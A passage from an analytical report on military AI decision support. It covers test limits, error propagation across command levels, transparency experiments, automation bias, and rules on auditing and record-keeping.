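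He doubts that explanations help with weapons that operate without supervision, since nobody is there to read them during the attack. Even when a person does supervise, an explanation may be useless. He cites two heat maps that looked almost the same, although one was supposed to show why a model might classify a picture as a Siberian husky and the other why it might classify it as a transverse flute. A fuller explanation would take too long to read in combat. He also fears that explanations will become a formality, because they suggest that anybody can operate any system that comes with them.

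Wood compares the people who should run such systems with the handlers of combat dogs. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, one of which means that Buddy has found food and needs to go on the leash. He could tell a stranger that this kind is faster and more frantic, but the stranger would not know Buddy's other sniffs well enough to compare them.

One of his military examples is less convincing. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood blames poor teamwork between people and machines, including a badly designed interface, rather than opaque software. But an interface exists partly to show people what the system has measured, so the case doesn't separate teamwork from explanation as clearly as he suggests.

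It is also unclear how far an argument about weapons applies to advice. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI often don't apply to another. The same must be true of defences. The paper finds that weapons with narrow autonomy mainly raise questions of reliability. A system that recommends targets also lets people hand over the decision about who might die. Somebody has to weigh a recommendation against other considerations, and knowing the reasons for it helps.

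The main difficulty for a chain of command is that familiarity with a system stays with its handler. A battalion operator may know from months of practice that the image model does badly in low sun, but the division receives only the model's output of 0.9. Buddy's sniffing shows why a written explanation may mean little to a distant headquarters, but the handler's knowledge doesn't reach that headquarters at all, so something else has to be sent up with the output.

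### Trusting a process without seeing into it

Most people trust a thermometer without knowing how it works, because such thermometers have a good record. Philosophers call the general idea reliabilism: a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Juan Durán has developed a version for computers, called computational reliabilism. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College, describes four indicators that it relies on:

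- verification and validation, which establish that the model is correct and gives accurate results
- robustness, meaning that the model represents the real world well in varied circumstances
- a history of successes and failures in use, with the circumstances of each
- expert knowledge, which people need in order to judge the other three

The last indicator still requires some insight, because experts have to judge whether the assumptions behind the model's design are adequate. They can do this once, before the model is used, rather than for every output. With the image model, an engineer might point out that a flood can wash away the riverbed under a bridge's piers, which aerial images can't show. Thousands of tests on bridges in the dry season would not have revealed this.

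### A statement of tested conditions

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, want developers to test systems under different operational conditions and tell users where they perform well and where they perform poorly. Other command levels could receive the same information as a statement attached to each output. Testers would write one part for each version of the system, and software would fill in the rest for the case at hand. For the bridge, it might look like this:

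| Condition | Tested range | This case |
|---|---|---|
| Type of bridge | Concrete | Concrete |
| Age of images | Up to 24 hours | Unknown |
| Camera angle | 30 to 60 degrees | 45 degrees |
| River above normal level | Up to 1 metre | Unknown |

If "unknown" counts as outside the range, the battalion can't report 0.9. The brigade instead receives "no tested assessment" and the two reasons. Nobody at any level has to notice A1, the assumption that the images were taken after the last flood, because the testers made image age a condition months earlier.

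A commander may still decide that an untested reading is better than none. The software should allow this but record who made the decision and which conditions the case failed to meet. This simplifies an audit because the investigator can first check whether the use was within the limits and, if not, who permitted it. At Al Hawijah, a written limit excluding targets that contained explosives would have ruled out the damage model's estimate for a bomb factory.

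Wide limits on use take many test cases to justify. To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails in fewer than one case in a hundred, testers need 299 independent cases in a row without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If they want this assurance separately for every combination of three bridge types, three river levels and three camera angles, they need 27 × 299 = 8,073 cases. Few armies have pictures of that many flooded bridges and records of which ones held, so the limits they can justify will usually be narrow.

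A large number of training images is no substitute for testing. Wood and colleagues discuss the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose algorithm reportedly learned from more than 800,000 frames, which they calculate is just over nine hours of film at cinema speed. The developers probably chose the frames with care, as the paper acknowledges, but a commander can't tell from the total whether any of them showed a tank in snow.

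Like a list of assumptions, the statement includes only what somebody thought of. If the testers never varied the railings, a model that depends on the railings can still pass every test. A heat map might have alerted the testers to this dependence, and that is the use of explanation that Wood endorses.

### Physical laws and human behaviour

Some systems do so many things that nobody could write such a statement for them. CSET therefore tells commanders to ask whether a system has a well-defined scope and whether its users understand it. As an example of a narrow scope, Probasco and colleagues describe a tool that uses an image to work out which areas a sniper at a given point could see. Testers can check its answers on the ground. Assistants built on language models have a much wider scope. They offer to identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft courses of action and send commands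 to vehicles. Because such an assistant converses like a companion, users are likely to ask it for things that nobody has tested.

A narrow scope doesn't help if conditions change. Models that predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Probasco and colleagues mention research that is closer to the bridge example, on finding flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

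They think predictions deserve extra scrutiny unless they rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data, as a calculation of where a ballistic missile will land does. Weather follows such laws, and instruments record it constantly, yet forecasts are reliable only for about a week. Forecasting an uprising is much harder because there are at most a few hundred past uprisings to learn from, and people's intentions are visible only through what they say and do. Commanders receive tactical and operational models that are not based on physics, although researchers have adequately validated few of them, according to a review that the paper cites.

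A strict rule against untested use would therefore rule out most software that forecasts enemy behaviour. Probasco and colleagues suggest the milder step of changing the software's output. It could report that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90 per cent of past cases with the same indicators, instead of "there is a 90% chance of an uprising". The next headquarters can then ask how many cases there were and where they occurred.

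The ICRC's reasons for caution apply most strongly to systems that predict or recommend. A forecast of adversaries' behaviour may do well in tests and still fail if they deliberately make the training data obsolete. A recommendation is also closer than a map to replacing a commander's judgement about whether a target is lawful. Probasco and colleagues cite a further warning from Holland Michel's study for the ICRC that a system's biases can grow stronger when they match those of its users.

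Test results also depend on the people who use and oversee the software. Probasco and colleagues cite a press report about Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems. Staff reportedly used them with extensive oversight before October 2023, but policy then changed and staff stopped examining targets one by one. A trial with careful reviewers would be a poor guide to how the same software performs without them. This supports CSET's recommendation that armies regularly certify the unit that uses a system as well as qualify its operators.

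### Plans that nobody can check in advance

Pfaff accepts testing for systems that classify things. If a model labels a vehicle as a tank, a person can usually check the sensor data. He objects that measures of reliability help least with plans and with forecasts of what an enemy intends. Nobody can check beforehand whether a plan will work, and the result may not show whether it was a good one. If the division sends its water reserve and the convoy gets through, the bridge may have held by luck. Sending the water may have been the best choice on the information available even if the bridge collapses.

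Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying a vehicle, has a right answer that more data can help to find. A mystery, such as an enemy's intentions, may have an answer that nobody can recognise even after finding it. He adds that a good record gives little assurance in a new situation, and that an output can be true without being useful.

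Supporters of testing can reply that a staff can score a planning system over many exercises even if it can't score a single plan. Those scores are useful only as far as the opponents in the exercises resemble the real one. Supporters could also accept the objection and conclude that if nobody can test a system's plans, commanders should use the system only to suggest options that officers then work out for themselves.

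### Fit instead of reliability

Commanders already use tools they don't understand, Pfaff notes, because other people calibrate the tools and check the results. He proposes judging the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures by how well it fits its environment, roughly as a biologist might judge an animal, rather than demanding full explanations. A mosquito, for example, has very limited mental abilities but can detect what it needs and what threatens it. An army's arrangement fits well enough if it lets commanders understand the situation and adapt faster than the enemy can.

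He divides fit into three parts. Representational fit concerns whether the picture the system gives its users is accurate and up to date, whether it shows its own uncertainty, and whether producing it takes so much radio traffic that an enemy could find the headquarters. Inferential fit concerns the explanations that people and software build from that picture. A good explanation accounts for the evidence, agrees with what the staff already knows, and gives the commander enough to act on. Adaptive fit concerns what happens afterwards, including how good the decisions are and whether the system improves with feedback.

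Pfaff suggests specific calculations for only a few of his 13 measures. The table sorts them by what a staff would need.

| Part of fit | Software could calculate now | People would have to score | Clear only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | Age of the data, use of power and bandwidth, detection of anomalies, share of inputs unlike the training data | Level of detail, flexibility, intelligibility | |
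| Inferential | Some contradictions between databases | Plausibility, overall coherence, fit with the context, value for action | |
| Adaptive | Time from a new report to a revised output | Quality of the alternatives considered | Quality of the decisions, benefit of the revisions |

For the detection of anomalies, he recommends the F1 score, which combines two rates. Suppose that 40 bridges in a region have hidden damage, and the software flags 50 bridges, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 30/50 = 0.6 and its recall is 30/40 = 0.75, so

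F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

The score gives precision and recall equal weight. A commander who fears a collapse more than a wasted inspection should ask for the recall separately, because it shows that the software missed a quarter of the damaged bridges.

The share of inputs unlike the training data would be especially useful to other command levels. If 12 of the 60 bridges a battalion assessed this week were of a type missing from the training data, the share is 20 per cent. If that share rose, the division would know that the tested conditions no longer matched the region.

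The measure of coherence depends on how data move between command levels. Pfaff adopts three layers of data from an unpublished 2024 monograph by Joseph O'Callaghan. Foundational data, such as maps, supply networks and policies, change slowly and serve as a common reference. Contextual data describe the wider operation, and situational data come from sensors and units at the scene. Software joins the layers by keeping one digital object for each person, place or thing, and every level adds its own information to that object.

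The bridge would be one such object. Its type and design load would come from the foundational layer, the rise of the river from the contextual layer, and the battalion's assessment from the situational layer. If the river rose on Monday and nobody can show that the images were taken after that, software could flag the assessment as unsupported. This would expose A1 even if no one had listed it as an assumption or tested for it. But every level shares the foundational layer, so a mistake there, like the outdated entry for the school in Minab, would make wrong conclusions look coherent.

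Pfaff reports no trial of these measures, and the ones meant for plans share some of the problems he finds elsewhere. He warns that people who trust an output because it matches their experience may reinforce their own biases, yet he proposes that operators score how plausible a hypothesis is. He also concedes that a staff can fully assess a decision only after carrying it out. His proposal is strongest where software can do the counting, and it works well there alongside a statement of the conditions tested.

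### Reliable systems in an unreliable chain

Suppose a battalion's software examines aerial images and reports which of ten river crossings are open. Testers tried it in all kinds of floods, and its reports were right 95 per cent of the time. The brigade's software uses these reports to predict how long a convoy will take. In tests on 500 past convoys, 95 per cent of its predictions were right to within half an hour. But no more than two crossings were closed during any of those journeys.

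In the current flood, the battalion's software correctly reports that six crossings are closed. The brigade's software has no data on the queues that form when all the traffic has to use four bridges, so it predicts three hours for a journey that takes seven.

Neither system malfunctioned, and the battalion's system made no mistake. The brigade system's 95% accuracy holds only for inputs like those in its tests. A staff that multiplied the two test results would expect the chain to be right in about 90% of cases (0.95 × 0.95). If the brigade system's accuracy falls to 50% when more than two crossings are closed, the chain is right in only about 48% of cases (0.95 × 0.5) during a severe flood, when the division most needs it.

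Probasco and colleagues warn about systems that meet a setting unlike the one they were trained on. In a chain, another system's correct output can amount to such a setting. The conditions that tests support for the whole chain are therefore narrower than the battalion's own statement suggests. If C₁ and C₂ are the tested conditions of the two systems, and f₁(x) is what the first system reports in situation x, the chain's conditions are

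C = {x in C₁ for which f₁(x) is in C₂}

The first system's tests must cover the situation, and the second system's tests must cover what the first system sends in that situation. In the example, these conditions exclude every flood that closes more than two crossings, although the battalion's statement includes such floods.

The brigade's software can enforce this limit by comparing each input with its own statement. It would then have rejected a report of six closed crossings and sent the division the reason for the missing arrival time. This check still misses some problems. Testers may have covered floods and night convoys separately but never together. The two systems may also define a word differently. If the battalion's software marks a crossing as open when one lane is usable, but the brigade's definition requires two, the prediction will be wrong even though every value is within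 the range.

Testing the chain as a whole would catch more of these problems, but it takes a lot of work when units combine systems freely. With four possible systems at each of three levels, there are 64 chains, and an update to any one system affects 16 of them. Even an update that improves a system can cause trouble. Suppose that the brigade's planner drops the backup route whenever a bridge's probability exceeds 0.95. The old image model never went above 0.9, but a better one gives some bridges 0.97, so convoys begin to set out without a backup route, a situation no one has tested. A statement of tested conditions should therefore list the version of every system that contributed to the output, so that the division can check whether anyone has tested those versions together.

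## Whether commanders and staff use the assumptions they are shown

Suppose the battalion reports the bridge with a probability, a link to the aerial images, a list of assumptions and the conditions in which testers tried the image model. The list includes A1, the assumption that the aircraft flew after the last flood, and every level passes it on. At division, a tired logistics officer sees a recommendation to commit the water reserve with a lot of supporting material under it. The officer takes the material as a good sign and approves the recommendation without A1 affecting the decision.

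All five approaches depend on someone acting on what they disclose. Limits on use depend on this least, because software can enforce them unless a commander overrules it.

### Accepting the sound and rejecting the unsound

*Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* (2017) states that a person who supervises several uncrewed vehicles should rely on the software's recommendations only when they are correct and know when to reject one. Researchers have to report both how often people accept correct recommendations and how often they reject incorrect ones, because a display that improves one can easily worsen the other.

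The table shows four invented staffs, each of which receives 100 recommendations. Eighty are sound and 20 are not.

| Staff | Sound ones accepted | Unsound ones accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 56 |
| Trusting | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74 |
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |
| Discerning | 68 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 84 |

The wary staff accepts 60 per cent of the recommendations and the trusting staff accepts 90 per cent, but neither can tell a sound one from an unsound one. If a new display led the wary staff to accept 90 per cent too, its trust would rise and it would make more right decisions, simply because most of the recommendations are sound, but it would also carry out six more bad plans.

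The discerning staff makes only four more right decisions than the staff that accepts everything. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how much harm a mistake can do. If an unsound plan can send a town's last water to a collapsed bridge, accepting four such plans rather than 20 matters far more than the total in the last column.

Many experiments ask participants how much they trust the software, and some report little else. Trust can rise for a good reason, such as people learning that the software reliably flags its uncertain recommendations. But it can also rise because the screen looks thorough, and researchers can't tell from a trust rating alone which of these happened.

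### A model of what software should show

Most of the relevant experiments use situation awareness-based agent transparency, a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. They drew on the work of the psychologist Mica Endsley, who divides situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The model specifies the information that software should give a person at each step.

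| Level | What the software shows | In the bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plan | Send the convoy and the water reserve over the bridge |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The bridge is sound, and speed counts for more than safety |
| 3 | Its predictions, the chance of success and the uncertainty | The convoy has a 0.72 chance of arriving on time |

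The model's three levels are independent, so a display can show predictions without reasons. The aim is to let people correct the software as well as understand it. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen et al., 2018) gives the example of a planner that lists the three constraints it considered. An officer who has read an intelligence report can then instruct the planner to ignore the third. The 2018 version of the model also includes information passed from the person to the software about what the person is doing and who is responsible for which tasks.

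Such a display, like any explanation from the division's system, covers only what that system takes into account. If the brigade sends only its estimate, A1 will therefore not appear on any of the three levels.

### What the experiments found

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the model with college students who played the operator of a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles defending a base. For every mission, a software planner recommended a best plan and a second-best one. Each student completed three blocks of eight missions. One block showed only the basic plan, another added the planner's reasoning, and another added its predictions with their uncertainty. In three missions per block, the planner's top recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent, so a student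 who always followed it would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time.

The students accepted good recommendations and rejected bad ones most accurately when they saw everything. They took no longer to decide, and their workload was no heavier by their own ratings or by objective measures. Earlier research had usually found that such gains required more time and effort. This study is the best evidence that disclosure helps, because it directly measured how well people used the recommendations.

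Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen and separated uncertainty from the other predictions. The students again performed best when shown the most information, including the uncertainty, and their workload did not increase. This time they took significantly longer, presumably because they were reading. A few extra seconds matter little for one operator, but a staff that handles hundreds of recommendations a day might stop taking the time to read.

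Another series of studies used a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot's display, and answered questions about what it was doing and why. They understood its reasons and predicted its next moves better when the display included the robot's predictions. Also showing uncertainty brought no further benefit. The effects were modest. The choice of display accounted for roughly 6 to 10 per cent of the variation in scores. An earlier experiment with a similar robot, *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (2015), found that transparency helped people adjust their trust but did not improve their awareness of the situation.

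*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports on two of these studies and notes that trust stopped rising once the display included uncertainty. That is not a failure, because a warning that a bridge may not hold should not make an officer more trusting.

Showing uncertainty also helped in experiments on identifying targets. In work by Helldin and colleagues, described in Chen's review, people using an automatic classifier got more targets right when they could see how accurate the sensors were and how uncertain the result was, but they took longer and found the work harder. *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (Riveiro and colleagues, 2014) tested experienced air traffic operators instead of students. Those who saw the uncertainty in the sensor data needed fewer attempts to settle on an identification.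 That is encouraging, although needing fewer attempts is only an improvement if the identification is correct.

### One detail too many

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found a case in which people performed worse when given more information. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated area while watching for threats and answering messages from a commander. A software assistant called RoboLeader suggested route changes, and two of its six suggestions in each scenario were wrong. Some participants saw only the recommendation. Others also saw the reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead". A third group saw the reason and how old the information was, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour".

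In the first experiment, participants knew about events on their present route but nothing about the alternative. Those who saw the reason for RoboLeader's suggestions accepted fewer bad ones and chose better routes than those who saw no reason, and they did not feel busier. Participants who were also shown the age of the information did about as badly as those who saw no reason. Both of these groups reported more trust in RoboLeader than the group that did best, so choosing a display by trust alone would have led to the wrong choice.

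The harmful detail was the age of a report, so printing a date may not solve the bridge problem. Wright and colleagues blame ambiguity. If a report of fog is an hour old, the fog may still be there or may have lifted, and a busy person has no quick way to tell. The date of the bridge images has the same defect, because "images taken Sunday, 09:00" is useful only to someone who knows when the river rose. A clearer entry would include that information: "The images are from Sunday. The river rose on Monday. Nobody has inspected the bridge since."

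Nobody has shown that the clearer wording would help. The experiment had no version with an unambiguous age, so it cannot separate the effect of ambiguity from that of having more to read. Chen's review acknowledges that the result might have been different with clearer information.

The second experiment gave participants information about both routes, and this time the reasons made little difference to how readily they accepted bad suggestions. Personality mattered more, and among participants who saw reasons, those who had described themselves as less prone to complacency did better than the rest. The ambiguous age was again associated with poorer performance and quicker decisions.

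Researchers call the problem automation-induced complacency or automation bias, and it is most likely when people are busy and inexperienced and the software is usually right. But accepting a bad recommendation isn't always a lapse. Wright and colleagues point out that earlier experiments with RoboLeader could not distinguish complacent people from those who realised they did not know enough to overrule it. A division officer who can't see the river is in much the same position as the second group. If four out of five recommendations are sound and the officer can't tell which, accepting all of them gives the most right decisions. Telling the officer to be more vigilant will achieve very little without a way to check them.

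### Letting people ask for the detail

If too much detail does harm, one remedy is to hide it until someone wants it. Vered and colleagues tested this in *Demand-Driven Transparency For Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, an OZCHI workshop paper. Their 36 students used uncrewed vehicles to monitor sites on land and at sea. A software planner offered two plans, and the students chose the better one or rejected both. In one version, they had to go through the planner's information in a fixed order, starting with what it had perceived, then what it inferred, then what it predicted. In the other, they opened whichever parts they wanted.

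| Measure | Fixed order | On demand | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 50.56% | 55.00% | 0.31 |
| Response time, as given in the paper | 64.99 | 55.46 | 0.04 |
| Trust | 3.66 | 4.04 | 0.01 |
| Usability | 2.13 | 2.23 | 0.25 |

Students who could choose were about 15 per cent faster and trusted the planner more. The paper also reports that they performed better and found the system much easier to use, but neither difference is statistically significant. Choosing therefore saved time without detectably harming decisions, though a study of 36 students could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

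That result is still useful to a staff, because most recommendations are routine and nobody wants to read the assumptions behind every delivery of blankets. But it does not solve the problem of A1, because a person who doesn't suspect that the images are old has no reason to open the tab that would reveal it. Software could leave most details closed but automatically open any assumption that nobody has confirmed and that would reverse the recommendation if false. Vered and colleagues did not test this combination.

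### Agreement, experience and haste

Readers' trust in a recommendation may also depend more on whether they already agree with it than on its explanation. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study run under a contract with the US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the study, 263 civilians without medical training, mostly recruited through Reddit, chose which of two casualties to treat first. They then rated their trust in an artificial decision-maker that had faced a similar case and made either the same kind of choice or the opposite one. Some saw its explanation immediately, some could open it with a button, and some got none.

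The odds of participants giving a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the artificial decision-maker had made the same choice as they had. Removing the explanation, rather than leaving it behind a button, multiplied the odds by 0.64, but this effect was not statistically significant. Showing the explanation by default made no detectable difference.

Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations had most effect on people who already agreed with the AI. Their own figures do not support this. The 0.64 applies to participants whom the AI had contradicted. For those it agreed with, the model multiplies this by a further 1.41, which gives

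0.64 × 1.41 ≈ 0.90

so losing the explanation hardly mattered to them. If anything, explanations made more difference to people who disagreed, though the 1.41 could easily be chance as well and the study is too small to settle the question.

The evidence for a link between agreement and trust is stronger, and this link should worry a commander. A planner who already prefers the northern route will tend to trust software that recommends it, whether or not the road is open. The study can't show whether this leads to worse decisions, because its dilemmas had no right answer.

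Knowing something about AI does not reliably protect people from relying on it too much either. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a survey experiment in nine countries in which members of the public identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this levelled off only among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make a staff more credulous than no course at all. The study did not test this, because it compared people who already differed in what they knew and did not train anyone, and its respondents were not officers.

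Time pressure harms performance, though its effect seems to depend on when people see the advice. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had people search X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. When the software's advice came before the inspection, the shorter time harmed performance both with and without the software's help. When the advice came after the inspection, the shorter time harmed only those who worked without the software. In most conditions, people and software together still did worse than the software would have done alone.

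A headquarters could copy the better order by having the officer enter a provisional choice, and perhaps the main reason for it, before the screen shows the recommendation. This takes a minute and gives an auditor a record of what the officer thought before seeing the recommendation, which is otherwise very hard to obtain. However, searching a suitcase is much simpler than planning a relief operation, and an officer in a hurry may learn to type anything that makes the recommendation appear.

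### Officers with a language model

No controlled trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether serving officers reject an AI system's unsound recommendations more often when they can see its assumptions. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, do describe two wargame exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o.

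In the first, a team on a course for theatre-level staff officers was playing a game set in the Pacific. The organisers had discouraged the team from using the model, Donovan, at the start. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked it for a plan and received one that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the problem 30 minutes into the game, but one of them still defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change course.

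By then, the team knew that it lacked resources the plan assumed it had, but the machine's approval still carried weight. A longer list of assumptions would have done little to help that player, though it might have helped the team half an hour earlier, before the plan had shaped everyone's thinking.

In the second exercise, Army strategists on their basic course drafted a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor Donovan raised Taiwan, which the facilitator considered essential. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute Donovan's omission to an inherent inability of such models to reason about unprecedented situations. One exercise with one model can't establish that. The human strategists missed Taiwan too, and neither the scenario nor their papers had mentioned it. GPT-4o was also an old model by the time the article appeared. The exercise does show that staff should not rely on the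 software to notice what they have all overlooked.

In the same exercise, the students ended up with a far less aggressive proposal than the one the machine had first recommended, which is a little evidence against the fear of anchoring. Wilcox and Metcalf rightly call their evidence anecdotal. They recommend that planners think about a problem before they put it to a model, which fits the luggage experiment well. They also recommend that planners see models fail in training and stop using them whenever they no longer understand their own plan. They argue that the person who briefs the plan has to take responsibility for its consequences.

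### What each command level can do with an assumption

Mercado's students could correct the planner because its mistakes were about things they could know, such as the commander's intent. An assumption is much less useful to somebody who can't check it. The battalion can look at the images again or send a soldier to the river. The brigade can check distances, loading times and road reports. The division can't tell whether A1 is true, but it is the only level that knows what else it needs the water for.

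| Level | What people there can check | What to show them |
|---|---|---|
| Battalion | The images, the flight log and the bridge | Which parts of the image affected the rating, any missing date, and the tested conditions |
| Brigade | Distances, timings and road reports | The bridge's probability, A1 and who can confirm it, and the calculation of the arrival time |
| Division | Water stocks, priorities and other uses for the reserve | The recommendation, the few assumptions that would reverse it, and whom to call about each |

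This allocation follows from what each level knows, but nobody has tested it. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue more generally that military AI needs the trust of operators, commanders, political leaders and the public, and that commanders should understand enough about the software to challenge it. Trust of that kind helps an army adopt AI, but the officer at division also needs a way to contact the battalion.

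Someone has to choose the "few assumptions", and arithmetic can help. The division should see A1, because old images would lower the chance from 0.72 to 0.40, which is below the division's threshold of 0.65 for the convoy. If one truck may load slowly, but this would lower the chance only to 0.70, the brigade can leave that detail out.

The rule can fail when several small doubts add up. For example, two possible delays might each lower the chance to 0.68. Neither would change the decision alone, so the brigade mentions neither. If both occur, and each cuts the chance by the same proportion as it would alone, the result is about 0.64, and the division should have kept its water. Software could test such combinations before leaving any doubts out, but it would need the division's threshold, which a brigade often doesn't know.

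Wright's two experiments give some support for fitting the explanation to the reader. Reasons helped most when participants had little other information, so they may be useful to a division, which knows little about the bridge. Chen's review suggests adjusting the amount of reasoning to what the operator knows about the task and to the operator's personality. An army could adjust for knowledge by command level. Adjusting for personality seems less practical, because a headquarters probably wouldn't give its general less information after a questionnaire found the general prone to complacency.

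### An experiment across three levels

No published experiment appears to have tracked an AI system's recommendation through two or more command levels, with people at each level deciding what to pass on and someone at the top deciding whether to accept it. The studies based on Chen's model paired one person with one system. In the chain experiments on triclosan, people passed on information, but nobody had to accept or reject a recommendation at the end.

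A suitable experiment would have three serving officers act as battalion, brigade and division. The battalion receives an image model's output and the aircrew's logbook. It reports to the brigade, which plans a convoy and reports to the division, which accepts or rejects a recommendation about its reserve. Each chain of three officers works through 12 cases, and in three of them an assumption at battalion level is false. In one, the logbook shows that the aircraft flew before the flood. Officers may telephone each other, but every call uses some of their available time.

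The organisers would assign chains at random to different report formats. One group could send only conclusions, and another could add the two or three assumptions that would reverse the decision, each with the name of someone who can check it. Other groups could test probabilities or a full record that opens on request. The main results would be the share of sound recommendations that the division accepts and the share of unsound ones it rejects. The organisers would also use the reports and calls to find the desk where each false assumption disappeared.

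This would take a lot of officers. Suppose that with conclusions alone the division rejects 40 per cent of unsound recommendations, and the organisers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent. At the usual level of significance, the number of unsound cases they need for each format is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 94

With three such cases per chain, that means 32 chains, or 96 officers, for each format. The number needed is somewhat higher, because decisions by the same chain tend to resemble each other. It would be higher still if the organisers made errors as rare as they may be in a good system. That would be more realistic, because people grow complacent with software that is nearly always right.

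A cheaper version would record what a few battalion and brigade officers send up in each format, then show those messages to a larger number of officers playing the division. It would still capture what people leave out when they report upward. But the division officers could no longer call the battalion, so the experiment would not measure any benefit from knowing whom to call.

Either version could include a test for auditors with little extra work. A week after the exercise, someone who took no part in it would get only the stored reports and try to work out which assumption had failed, who could have known, and who had accepted the recommendation anyway.

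## Who is required to keep the record, and who may examine it

In that experiment, the organisers would give the auditor every stored report. After a real bridge collapses under a convoy, an investigator needs someone who had a duty to keep the reports, still has them, and is willing to show them. Military rules create such duties mainly for weapons, and much less for software that advises a staff.

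### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

The most detailed American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It binds the whole department, including the combatant commands, and requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to use technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. Scharre (2023) notes that this clause was new in 2023 and links it to the spread of deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain.

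The directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to the battalion's image model, the brigade's planner or the division's AI system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it also excludes software that recommends targets to a commander. The directive requires senior officials to approve a weapon again if its algorithms or intended surroundings change substantially, but it has no similar requirement for replacing the model in a convoy planner. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which chose the target in Belgrade.

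The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted by memorandum in 2020, apply to all its AI. One of the five principles, "traceable", calls for auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. An engineer could document them all months before the flood. But A1, the assumption that the aircraft took the images after the last flood, concerns one use of the system on one day, and the principle doesn't clearly require anyone to record it.

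A later memorandum, from 2021, set out six tenets for putting responsible AI into practice. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said the requirements for their projects were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps, and some projects were at an early stage. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said practice varies because the tenets are in a memo, which is "not a department instruction".

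Allies have similar texts. NATO adopted its Principles of Responsible Use with its AI strategy in 2021. The British Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), on dependable AI, in 2024. Dozens of states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023.

| Text | Covers decision support | Binding | What people should be able to examine or understand |
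|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Yes, within the US department | A weapon's technologies and data sources |
| US AI Ethical Principles | Yes | Through the directive for weapons, otherwise through a memorandum | Methods, data sources, design and documentation |
| NATO principles | Yes | A political commitment | Methods, sources and procedures |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Yes, within UK defence | Systems and their outputs |
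| Political Declaration | Yes | No | Methods, data sources, design and documentation |

None of the principles behind these texts mentions assumptions, or outputs that one headquarters passes to another. The Army's planning doctrine and ICD 203, the standard for American intelligence analysts, do call for people to state their assumptions. But both were written for a staff's or an analyst's own reasoning, so a brigade planner could follow the doctrine carefully and still treat the battalion's 0.9 as a fact.

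In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain that a weapon's false identification can kill someone immediately, while a decision support system's does harm only if a person acts on it. This is a reason why weapons come first. Yet decision support affects more of the process, because it also helps to set goals and draw up target lists before a mission, while autonomous weapons operate only during one. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that states could reasonably add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks or do neither, and recommend that states consider whether they need separate talks. If harm depends on a person acting, a record of who acted and what they knew matters more for decision support than for a weapon.

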